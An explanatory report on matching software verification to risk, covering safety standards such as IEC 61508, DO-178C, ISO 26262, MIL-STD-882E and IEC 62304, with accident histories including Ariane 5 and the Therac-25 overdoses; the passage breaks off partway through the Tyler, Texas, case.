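# Software and AI control failures and the case for matching verification to risk

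## What it means to match verification to risk

Computers fly airliners, space out trains, control radiotherapy doses and shut down nuclear reactors when a reading goes out of range. Engineers call such systems safety-critical because a malfunction can injure people or damage their surroundings. Proportionate verification is the rule that the more likely and more harmful a failure would be, the more thoroughly someone should check the system before anyone depends on it. In a public lecture, *Safety-Critical Systems* (2017), the computer scientist Martyn Thomas puts the temperature controller in a domestic oven at the low end of the scale and the interlocking that keeps railway signals and points in agreement at the high end.

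Safety standards have long followed some version of the rule, but it rests on several separate claims, any of which could be false.

### Verification and validation

Verifying a system means checking that it meets its written specification. Validating it means checking that the specification, and the system built to it, do what people need in real use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) phrases the two as the questions "did we build the system right" and "did we build the right system?" The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) traces the terms to the Latin *veritas*, truth, and *valere*, to be worth something.

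A system, such as a pedestrian crossing, can pass the first check and fail the second. Crossings in Britain and the United States are timed for a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second, which gives 4.2 seconds of green signal on a road 5 metres wide. Suppose an engineer specifies that duration and a programmer builds a controller to match. If a tester presses the button a thousand times and the green lasts 4.2 seconds every time, the controller passes verification.

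Western, Withall and colleagues (2025), in *Why didn't the senior citizen cross the road?*, analysed timed walks by 1,110 people aged 65 and over with limited mobility. Their average speed was 0.77 metres per second, so the average participant would need 6.5 seconds to cross. When the green ends, that person would have walked about 3.2 metres, with nearly 2 left. Only 17 of the 1,110 walked fast enough. This group was frailer than most, but older people in general do not do much better. Webb, Bell and colleagues (2017), in *Crossing the road in time*, used 31,015 speed measurements from 10,249 people aged 60 and over, and 10% were fast enough.

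These figures do not measure injuries. Western and colleagues timed people walking indoors at a comfortable pace, and some of them could presumably hurry. Some newer crossings also have sensors that hold the traffic until the road is clear. But the figures do show that the specification does not fit many of the people who use the crossing. Western and colleagues suggest a green signal of about 7 seconds, assuming a walking speed of 0.7 metres per second. This changes a number in the specification, and further testing against the old number would never have led to that change.

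Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. They trace all of them to requirements validation, the step at which engineers establish that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. Their example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where nobody had dealt properly with a fault in a single sensor. This record doesn't show that aircraft makers could safely verify less, because the industry already verifies its critical software slowly and at great expense. The safer conclusion is that the rule of matching verification to risk has to cover validation as well, and "proportionate verification" is shorthand for both.

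### From fault to harm

A fault is a defect in a system, and a failure occurs when the system does not do what people require of it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues), the standard vocabulary of the field, calls a fault dormant until something activates it. Suppose the pedestrian crossing's program has a defect that gives drivers and walkers a green light at the same time, but only if somebody presses the button in the same hundredth of a second in which the lights change. Engineers call a fault that depends on the order or timing of two events a race condition. The fault is there from the day the crossing opens, but the first failure may come six years later.

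Avižienis and colleagues also describe two ways a system can fail. It may depart from its specification, as with the double green, or the specification may describe the job badly, as with the 4.2 seconds. Leveson, an engineer at MIT who examined five lost or crippled spacecraft in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, writes that in most such accidents the components "did not fail", because they met their specifications and the disaster came from their combined behaviour. As this report uses the word, the system as a whole did fail.

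A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if conditions are unfavourable. Two green signals at once at a crossing are a hazard, even if no car is coming and nobody is hurt. Thomas uses the word more loosely, for anything that may cause harm, but the narrower sense is more practical because engineers can look for a dangerous state and change the design to prevent it before an accident happens. Not every failure creates a hazard. A crossing that breaks down by showing red to everybody is unreliable, but it is safe as long as people obey it.

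Risk combines impact and likelihood. Impact, which safety standards call severity, is how much harm a failure would do, to whom and to how many. Likelihood is the probability of a failure. Engineers state it per hour for systems that run continuously, such as flight controls, and per demand for systems that act only when needed, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, but leaves the exact function open. That is sensible, because a failure that kills a hundred people once in a million years has the same average toll as one that kills a single person once in ten thousand years, yet many people would not treat them alike. According to the report, it is up to engineers, companies, regulators and the public to decide together how much risk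 is tolerable. The answer depends on the setting, so the same aircraft may have one tolerable risk in airline service and another in military use.

### Why software does not fail like a worn part

Safety engineering took many of its methods from chemical plants and oil refineries, where pipes corrode and valves stick. A new valve is usually sound, but it ages and fails at an unpredictable time. Records of similar valves give a failure rate. Inspection catches some of these failures early, and a spare covers the rest. Thomas explains that engineers of that period expected good practice to remove design mistakes, so they left them out of their calculations.

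Software does not wear out. Leveson calls it "pure design", so every error in it is a design error, introduced when someone specified, wrote or changed the program. Each error then causes a failure whenever the right circumstances occur. Installing a fresh copy does not help, because the copy contains the same error, as does every other machine running that version.

Fitting two of an unreliable part, the most familiar remedy, does not protect against a software fault that both share. Suppose a pump has a one in a thousand chance of failing during a journey. If two pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both is one in a million. Now suppose two computers run the same program on the same readings, and on one journey in a thousand a reading triggers a fault in that program. The fault occurs in both computers, so the chance of losing both is still one in a thousand. The second computer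 does help if a circuit board breaks in the first.

NASA (2022) says that redundant flight computers carrying the same software will normally fail together. This happened on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. According to *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996), the rocket had two navigation units with identical hardware and software, one of them on standby. The same design error shut down both units, which the Board called "healthy", and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence.

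Protection against a design fault has to come from something that differs from the software, so that it still works when the software is wrong. Engineers call this an independent safeguard. Prokop, who compiled 55 incidents for NASA in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, lists a manual backup, a dissimilar second program and a separate safety monitor among the options. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that a second program makes the whole system more reliable, but they warn that engineers cannot simply assume the two programs will fail independently, and that it is very hard to say how much reliability the second one adds.

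A program can have a likelihood of failure even if each of its faults always produces a failure under the same circumstances. Some engineers have called this idea a category mistake, but Thomas answers that the circumstances themselves arise at random. Nobody knows which inputs the program will receive next year, and nobody fully knows which inputs would make it fail. Probability can describe both kinds of ignorance. The resulting likelihood applies only to a program in a particular environment, so if the program moves to a new aircraft or a busier road, the old figure no longer applies.

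A learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules, has the same weakness, since copies of one trained model share its flaws. It is also harder to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers do not understand in detail how such components work and, for general-purpose models, have no system specification to check against. Engineers are left with external testing, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), which Bloomfield and Rushby think gives very low confidence.

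### The argument and its four premises

The case for proportionate verification depends on four premises:

1. Software in control can turn a small defect into a catastrophe.
2. The people involved tend to over-rely on it.
3. Deeper checking lowers the chance of failure.
4. Checking is costly, so its depth should follow the risk.

A small mistake in a program can cause great damage. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a ground program supplied thruster data in English units where the trajectory models needed metric ones. Copying a program also multiplies the harm, and Bloomfield and Rushby remark that minor risks may become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale.

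Over-reliance means trusting automated control more than the evidence for it warrants, and designers, operators, managers and regulators can all do it. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that the rocket's engineers had considered software correct until it was shown to be at fault, and recommended the opposite assumption. The team flying SOHO, a space observatory that watches the Sun, had twice recovered it from its emergency mode, and Leveson recounts how that success led to overconfidence before a four-month loss of contact in 1998. The office managing the American Titan rocket had halved its support for monitoring software work because the software was "mature, stable", and in 1999 one wrong constant in the software left a military satellite in a useless orbit. Thomas complains that regulators and customers far too often accept the argument that a program has proved itself in use elsewhere.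 Kroll and colleagues find overconfidence among both operators and regulators in the case of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine linked to several deaths in the 1980s.

Most of these people trusted a system because it had not failed before. That is reasonable for a valve, but a program with a dormant fault also works without failing until conditions change. Still, all of these cases come from accidents, and investigators rarely write reports about well-placed trust. The cases therefore show that over-reliance happens in all four groups, but not how common it is.

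Matching verification to risk makes sense only if deeper checking works, and that premise is the one most open to dispute. Thomas sees at best a weak correlation between the methods developers use and how often their software fails in service, with a possible exception for programs mathematically proved correct. He also cites an evaluation of aircraft software that found no discernible difference in defect levels between programs checked to the most demanding level and those checked to lower ones. One answer is that a count of defects is a poor guide to how dangerous each defect is. Another, from Bloomfield and Rushby, is that reaching the reliability critical systems need takes different methods, not just more effort with the ordinary ones. If they are right, "deeper" has to mean a different kind of evidence, such as a proof or an independent monitor where there had only been tests.

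Verification has to be proportionate to risk because checking takes time and money. NASA's software handbook acknowledges that a project trades the time it spends against the range of conditions it examines. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which Thomas quotes, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously justified. Standards apply the same principle by sorting systems into classes called integrity levels, with more checking at each higher level.

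Someone has to rate the risk before anyone can match the checking to it, and the raters are often the same designers, managers and regulators who are prone to over-reliance. Kroll and colleagues argue that organisations systematically underestimate risk, often by accepting a manufacturer's word that a component will almost never fail. An optimistic rating then leads to shallow checking of a dangerous system, even when the rule is applied correctly.

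Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the argument. Accident reports bear on how much harm small defects can do and on over-reliance, because investigators reconstruct what the software did and what people believed about it. Experiments can test over-reliance and the value of deeper checking, since a researcher can vary one thing at a time. Statistics determine how much anyone can know about the likelihood of a failure, especially a very rare one. The last premise depends on comparing the cost of another round of checking with the harm it can be expected to prevent.

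## How safety standards turn a risk rating into required checks

Engineers who build dangerous equipment usually follow a published industry standard that sets how thoroughly they must check it, and a regulator or a customer holds them to the standard. The National Academies describe a typical process in which engineers look for hazards, estimate the likelihood and impact of each, choose safeguards and write safety requirements. Then they design, verify and validate the system, and they keep monitoring it in use. The estimates of likelihood and impact produce a risk rating, and the standard requires a set of checks for each rating.

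The main schemes for conventional software rate impact on similar scales, from nuisance to death, but they differ widely in how they treat likelihood because nobody can dependably estimate how often a new program will fail.

### IEC 61508: a failure rate for each safety function

IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and several industries have adapted it to their own equipment. Engineers who use it start from a safety function, which is one protective action. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the example of a chemical reactor vessel where the system opens a relief valve and starts emergency cooling when the temperature gets too high.

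The engineers then work out how often that action may fail. Suppose the vessel overheats once every ten years, and the company and its regulator will tolerate an explosion no more than once in 20,000 years. In that time the vessel would overheat 2,000 times, so the protection may fail at most once in 2,000 times. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels, and one in 2,000 belongs to level 3. If the explosion could reach a nearby town, the tolerable rate would be lower and the function might need level 4. The rating combines the impact of an explosion with the likelihood that the vessel overheats, and engineers assign it before anyone has estimated how often the software fails.

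Thomas lists the bands for functions that run all the time, and Ladkin and Littlewood give the limits for functions that act only when needed. The last column converts the upper end of each hourly band into years.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous use) | Failures per demand | Years per failure at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | under 1 in 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | under 1 in 100 | 114 |
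| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | under 1 in 1,000 | 1,140 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | under 1 in 10,000 | 11,400 |

Software takes the safety level of the function it performs. If a level 3 shutdown depends on a program, the part of the program that carries out the shutdown is level 3 too. Ladkin and Littlewood add that the rest of the program takes the same level unless the developers can show that it is separate from this part. So if they cannot show that the shutdown logic is separate from the code that draws the operator's screen, they have to treat the screen code as level 3 as well. This gives them a good financial reason to keep safety-critical functions small and separate from other code.

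The level then determines the methods. Tables in the standard mark techniques as "recommended" or "highly recommended" at each level, and a developer who skips a highly recommended one has to justify the choice. The standard highly recommends tests that run every statement from level 2 upwards and every branch from level 3. At level 4 it adds the strictest grade of test coverage, which the next part explains. Developers may also prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, though Thomas notes that the standard does not require this.

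The safety function has a numerical failure target, but Ladkin and Littlewood point out that developers don't have to demonstrate that the software meets its part of the target. They only have to use the prescribed methods. Ladkin and Littlewood think such a demonstration should be routine, but they know of very few cases in which anyone has provided an adequate one. (A later section discusses whether testing could ever show rates this low.) Thomas is harsher, finding no evidence for the way the standard assigns techniques to levels, and none that a developer who used every technique for level 4 would reliably achieve even level 1. This is a serious objection because each level is supposed to have a failure rate ten times lower than the level below it. A program's level 3 label is better read as a record of how carefully people developed it than as a measured failure rate.

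A standard could instead let developers choose their methods and defend the result. Thomas favours this approach, which he takes from a 2007 National Academies report, *Software for Dependable Systems*. It recommends that developers state exactly what the software will do and in what conditions, then assemble evidence that outsiders can review for at most a tenth of what it cost to produce. He knows of only one published standard for safety-critical software that works like this, the British Civil Aviation Authority's standard for air traffic equipment. It is understandable that fixed lists remain popular, because an assessor can tick off whether a team used a technique, but judging an original argument takes an expert.

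The edition in force dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. The revision separates the safety integrity level a function requires from the "systematic capability" a component has achieved through careful development, which people often confuse. DIN (2026), the German standards body, describes the software techniques in the draft as "graded against the required Systematic Capability". The new edition also has requirements for regression testing, which means repeating tests after a change to check that it didn't break something that used to work.

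### DO-178C: impact alone, and three grades of test coverage

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require any catastrophic failure condition, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, to be "extremely improbable". Their guidance defines this as a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Thomas repeats two derivations of this number from a review by the computer scientist John Rushby.

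The first derivation starts from a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, for a total of 100. If none of these conditions is expected to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of no more than about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour. The second derivation starts from the record of older aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, and dividing that tenth among the same 100 conditions again gives 10⁻⁹ per hour.

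The first calculation assumes a small fleet, but manufacturers now build some types in the thousands. If 5,000 aircraft each flew the same hours, and each of the 100 conditions only just met the target, the type would have about 50 catastrophic failures in its lifetime. Real airliners have far fewer, so most of these conditions are presumably much rarer than the target allows. Regulators have kept the target as an aid to engineering judgement.

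Developers of airliner software follow DO-178C, guidance that assigns software one of five levels based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft, regardless of how likely that failure is. Misjudging the effect, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, therefore weakens every check that follows from it.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Test coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | Modified condition/decision |
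| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious injury to a few people | Decision |
| C | Major: a significant extra burden on the crew, or discomfort or injury on board | Statement |
| D | Minor: a slight extra burden on the crew | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

Each level has its own list of objectives, such as showing that the code matches the design. Level A has the longest list, and level E has no objectives. At the higher levels, someone other than the person who did the work must check some of the results.

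Test coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Developers first write tests from the requirements, then run them and see which parts of the code they never reached. The three grades are easiest to understand on a single line of logic. After landing, an airliner raises panels on its wings called spoilers, which destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. A simplified rule might be: *if the wheels carry weight or the wheels are spinning, raise the spoilers.*

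| Test | Wheels carry weight | Wheels spinning | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Spoilers rise |
| 2 | No | No | Spoilers stay down |
| 3 | No | Yes | Spoilers rise |

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every instruction at least once. Test 1 alone does this, because it reaches the instruction that raises the spoilers. But a program that raised the spoilers all the time, even at cruising height, would also pass test 1.

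Decision coverage requires each decision to evaluate to both true and false. Tests 1 and 2 together achieve it, and test 2 would catch the program that always raises the spoilers. But neither test involves spinning wheels, so both would still pass if the programmer had left out "or the wheels are spinning".

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the result by itself. Comparing test 1 with test 2 shows this for weight, and comparing test 3 with test 2 shows it for spin. Test 3 would catch the missing words. The method stays practical as the logic grows. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but as few as 11 tests can satisfy MC/DC.

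MC/DC is still expensive on a large program. Thomas accepts that it may find errors other tests miss, but doubts that it is a good use of the money available for safety. It also cannot find a mistake in the rule being tested. If nobody considered that a wheel might spin briefly in flight as the landing gear comes down, the rule above would raise the spoilers in the air, and all three tests would still pass. Like the pedestrian crossing with the 4.2-second green, the program would pass verification and fail validation.

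### ISO 26262: situations and drivers

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, adapts IEC 61508 for cars. Engineers give each hazardous event three scores. Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly people could be hurt, exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the car is in a situation where the event would be dangerous, and controllability (C0 to C3) is how hard it would be for the driver or others on the road to avoid the harm. The scores place the event in one of four classes, from A (the least demanding) to D, or in no class, in which case the maker's ordinary quality management is enough.

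If a car brakes with full force on a motorway for no reason, a lorry behind could hit it at high speed and kill the people inside, so the severity is S3. Cars spend a lot of time on motorways, so the exposure is E4. The drivers behind have no warning and very little time to react, so an engineer would probably rate controllability C3. These are the highest scores, and together they give class D.

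If the designers instead fit an actuator that can only brake gently, the car could still slow down for no reason, but most drivers behind could react in time. Controllability would drop to C2 and, with the other scores unchanged, the class would fall to C. At C1, where nearly everyone could cope, it would fall to B. Lower exposure also lowers the class. If full braking could happen only in a very rare driving situation, scored E1, the class would be A.

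Exposure is the likelihood of being in a given driving situation, such as on a motorway, and an engineer can estimate it from records of how people drive. The rating leaves out the chance that the software will fail, which is the hardest number to estimate. As a result, much of the rating depends on controllability, which is a guess about how strangers will react in a second or two. A team that wants less work can easily make that guess optimistic.

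### MIL-STD-882E: control in place of likelihood

Under the US Department of Defense's standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), engineers rate the risks of a system as a whole by combining severity and probability in a matrix. A mishap that could kill someone or cause a loss of at least $10 million is catastrophic. Probability runs from "frequent" to "improbable", which usually means less than one in a million. A catastrophic mishap that is likely to occur sometime in the life of an item is a high risk, and an improbable one is a medium risk.

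For software the Department drops the probability scale. Its reason is that the probability of failure of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". Engineers ask instead how much control the software has over dangerous hardware, and they choose one of five categories:

1. Autonomous. The software controls the hardware, and nothing else can detect a problem and step in to prevent the accident.
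2. Semi-autonomous. The software controls the hardware, but an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene. This category also covers a display that an operator must act on immediately.
3. Redundant fault tolerant. Something or someone else must complete each command, and several independent mechanisms guard against each hazard.
4. Influential. The software gives an operator safety information, but the operator doesn't need to act on it to avoid an accident.
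5. No safety impact.

Severity and control together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 brings the most work.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 4 the developers only have to run safety-specific tests. At index 3 they must test in more depth and also analyse the requirements and the architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code. Software with index 5 needs no safety checks once a safety engineer has agreed that it does not affect safety.

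According to the Department, the index shows how much work is needed to find out whether a program is safe, not how risky it is, so a program with index 1 may be perfectly safe. If a team leaves out the analysis for index 1, the programme manager must either pay for it or prepare a formal request for someone in authority to accept a high risk. This is a sensible way to treat missing evidence. In most organisations an unchecked program looks no different from a safe one until it fails, whereas here the lack of checking is recorded as a risk that someone has to sign for. However, a manager who trusts the software too much can still request that signature instead of paying for the analysis.

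In practice, problems often start with the contract. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) describes the difficulty of getting buyers and developers to turn general aims into specific requirements. It provides a table of tasks for each index, which the parties may adjust if both agree. According to the guide, the whole safety programme will probably fall short if the contract leaves out the safety tasks. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) also finds that the military standard gives little detail on measures matched to each rating, and proposes borrowing from the car standard.

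Local versions can also be stricter. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement for one of its test organisations, treats a risk that MIL-STD-882E rates "serious" as "high".

The 2012 standard is still in force with one set of changes, which the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) incorporates. *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a Defense Department briefing, reports that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A successor, MIL-STD-882F, was to follow if the Department's standards council approved.

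### IEC 62304: assume that the software will fail

Medical device makers use IEC 62304, a standard for developing and maintaining software. Under the standard, the probability of a software failure "shall be assumed to be 1", according to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers. A developer therefore cannot justify lighter checks by arguing that a failure is very unlikely.

Assuming that software will fail replaces only the probability of failure, which nobody knows. The likelihood that a failure causes harm is still estimated at a later step. Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications* gives the example of a program that fails by choosing at random among five drugs. The developer treats the failure as certain, but the chance that the program wrongly chooses drug A is still one in five. The chance that drug A then harms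 the patient is a separate estimate, which a doctor can make better than a programmer can.

The rating takes three steps, which LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* presents partly as a decision tree. Every program starts in class C, the strictest.

1. Could a failure of the software lead to a hazardous situation? If it could not, the program is in class A.
2. If it could, do safeguards outside the software bring the risk down to an acceptable level? If they do, the program is also in class A.
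3. If the risk is still unacceptable, how bad could the injury be? A minor injury means class B, and a serious injury or death means class C.

According to the Johner Institute, makers of class A software must document the requirements, the release and, since 2015, the system tests. Class B adds the architecture and the remaining verification work, and class C adds the detailed design.

The published text is the 2006 edition as amended in June 2015 (IEC, 2015). Before the amendment, a hardware safeguard could lower a program's class from C to B or from B to A. The amendment replaced that rule with the decision tree, which lets a program that could otherwise kill somebody go directly to class A if the safeguards outside the program are good enough.

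A second edition of IEC 62304 would change the scale again, but it is still a draft, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), updated in October. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) explains that two levels of rigour would replace the three classes, with class A becoming level I and classes B and C becoming level II. A simpler scale would mean fewer arguments about classification, but a program that could bruise a patient would have the same rating as one that could kill. Members of a German standards committee seem to see this problem, as the Johner Institute reports that they are discussing whether manufacturers could use their own development plans to bring back something like classes B and C within level II.

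### Who does the checking

A rating can also decide who checks the work. People tend to miss their own mistakes, and a team that is behind schedule has a reason not to look for them. DO-178C therefore requires a second person for some tasks at the higher levels. The coming edition of IEC 61508 will also add requirements on levels of independence for safety assurance work (IEC, 2026).

NASA goes further than either. It sorts its software into classes by purpose. Class A covers software for crewed spaceflight, class B covers most software for uncrewed spacecraft, and lower classes cover ground support, research tools and ordinary office computing. Engineers decide separately whether a program is safety-critical, because a small ground tool can be dangerous too. For its most important missions, NASA has a permanent Independent Verification and Validation programme, based in Fairmont, West Virginia.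 The programme's engineers have their own managers and budget, so a project that is running late cannot simply tell them to stop.

### One pump, two ratings

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse sets. Suppose a pump for a strong painkiller has a race condition. If the nurse corrects the rate from 50 millilitres an hour to 5 just as the motor reads the setting, the screen shows 5 but the motor continues at 50. The patient receives ten times the intended dose and could die.

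If nothing else can stop the pump, the software gets the top rating under both schemes. Under IEC 62304, the developer assumes that the failure will happen, finds that it could kill someone and that no outside safeguard would prevent this, and assigns class C. Under MIL-STD-882E, a possible death is catastrophic and the software has full control of the motor, so the index is 1.

Now the manufacturer adds a flow sensor with its own circuit, which cuts the power if the drug runs too fast.

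| Version of the pump | IEC 62304 | MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard outside the software | Class C | Index 1 |
| One independent cut-off, good enough to make the risk acceptable | Class A | Index 1 |
| Several independent cut-offs, and a second controller that must complete each command | Class A | Index 2 |

A single good safeguard moves the program from the top class to the bottom under the medical standard, but it doesn't reduce the checks required under the military standard. There, it only changes the control category from 1 to 2, and the index stays at 1 because a death is still possible. Even with several cut-offs and a second controller, the military standard exempts the developers only from analyzing the code.

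The military scheme does give credit for safeguards once someone has found a defect. An appendix of non-mandatory guidance rates a known defect by how many independent interlocks or human actions remain to prevent it from causing a catastrophe. The risk is high with none, serious with one, medium with two and low with three. The race condition in the pump with a single cut-off would therefore be a serious risk.

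One argument for the medical approach is that an independent cut-off works against faults nobody has thought of. A small manufacturer may well protect patients better by building one than by spending the same money on studying its code. But the cut-off must really be independent. Suppose the sensor circuit reads the intended rate from the same memory as the motor. When the race condition occurs, the circuit compares a flow of 50 with a setting of 50 and leaves the pump running. An assessor who overlooked that connection would put the program in class A, and the manufacturer would not have to document the design that contains the fault.

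## Accidents in which software failure was treated as improbable

The Therac-25, a real radiotherapy machine, had the same kind of fault as the imaginary infusion pump in the last section, and it had no independent cut-off. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs its history from lawsuits and regulators' files. Official investigators also reconstructed how a Patriot missile battery failed to engage its target in 1991 and how an Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996. These accounts trace each fault from the program to the damage it did, and they record what the people responsible believed beforehand and which checks they left out.

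### Therac-25: a computer in place of interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had the Therac-25 on the market by late 1982. It installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. The machine treated tumours near the surface with a weak beam of electrons, which magnets swept over the area to spread the dose. For deeper tumours it turned the electrons into X-rays, which took about 100 times as much current because a filter absorbed most of the beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. It also had a third position, with a mirror and a light, which the operator used to line up the patient while the beam was off.

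The main danger was that the machine would fire at X-ray strength with the turntable in one of the other two positions. The previous model, the Therac-20, had the same danger, but AECL and a French partner, CGR, had built it by adding a computer to an older machine that could work without one, and they kept the older machine's protection. Separate circuits monitored the beam's sweep, and mechanical interlocks kept the machine from firing in an unsafe state. For the Therac-25, AECL decided that the computer could provide much of this protection and left out some of the hardware.

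A single programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the program for a still older model, the Therac-6, and borrowing routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the Therac-20 routines. He told a meeting of users that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL later admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it had no single test plan for the software.

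In March 1983 AECL analysed the safety of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes so that engineers can combine their probabilities. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. They counted only faulty hardware and random disturbances, such as electromagnetic noise, as causes of computer error. They assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", and they justified neither number.

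Suppose AECL's probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode applied to each treatment, and each of the eleven Therac-25 machines gave 30 treatments every day. AECL could then have expected one wrong mode in about 2,000 years, but the machines overdosed six patients in less than two years.

The medical standard IEC 62304, which came more than twenty years later, would have had the analysts assume that the software fails and then consider what else could stop the beam. The Therac-20 had circuits and interlocks to do this, while the Therac-25 relied mostly on more software.

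### How AECL answered the first reports

In June 1985 a patient in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat during treatment and told the technician that the machine had burned her. The technician said this was impossible. A typical single dose is about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and the clinic's physicist, Tim Still, later estimated she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. He asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without sweeping the beam. Three days later AECL's engineers told him it could not. The patient lost a breast and the use of her arm.

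Seven weeks after that accident, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, paused five times in one treatment while its screen showed that it had delivered no dose. The operator kept pressing the key to continue, which was normal practice. An AECL technician later estimated the patient's dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. The company's engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they suspected one of the small switches that sensed the turntable's position. They redesigned the switch arrangement and told hospitals that the new design was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude" (100,000 times). Yet AECL conceded in its final report on the incident that it could only suspect the cause. A consultant working for the clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable, and Canadian regulators asked AECL to install one, but the company did not do so at the time.

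The third overdose came in December 1985 in Yakima, Washington, where a patient developed red stripes on her hip. When the hospital wrote to AECL, the company's support supervisor answered that neither the machine nor an operator's mistake could have caused them, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out a malfunction because AECL had told them about the 100,000-fold improvement. Leveson and Turner think the software probably caused the Hamilton overdose, in which case AECL had improved a part that had not failed.

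In this case, people used a calculated number to justify a weak set of checks, and the number also made later evidence easier to dismiss. Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that in 30 years of taking part in software accident investigations and reading the reports, she always found that somebody had used a probabilistic risk assessment to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. Since all her cases come from accidents, they don't show how often such assessments mislead people.

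Leveson's alternative is the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which accepts only verifiable evidence, such as measurements and test results, and excludes probabilities of future events. Before 1963 the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. In the next 54 years it lost none that was in the programme. A programme like this changes many things at once, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of excluding probabilities.

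### The editing fault: a correction made within eight seconds

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, prepared a patient for electron treatment. She typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, a common slip because most patients had X-rays, and then corrected it. What happened next can be reconstructed from AECL's later description of the program, which Leveson and Turner clarify.

1. When the operator had filled in the form and reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, the keyboard routine marked the data as complete. It had already stored the treatment mode in two neighbouring bytes of memory.
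2. The set-up routine read one of these bytes, which still meant X-rays, and loaded the beam settings for X-rays. It then began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line.
4. A different routine, which moved the turntable, read the other byte. This now meant electrons, so the turntable went to the electron position.
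5. While the magnets were moving, the set-up routine repeatedly called a short delay routine, which was supposed to look for edits. But it only looked while a certain flag was on, and it switched that flag off at the end of its own first run. It missed every edit after that.
6. The set-up routine then looked at the mark that the data were complete. The mark meant only that the cursor had reached the command line at some point, so a change in progress did not remove it. The program went on to the next stage.

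The machine was now ready to fire at X-ray strength with the turntable set for electrons, while the screen showed the prescription the operator wanted. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations gave a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to a spot about a centimetre across.

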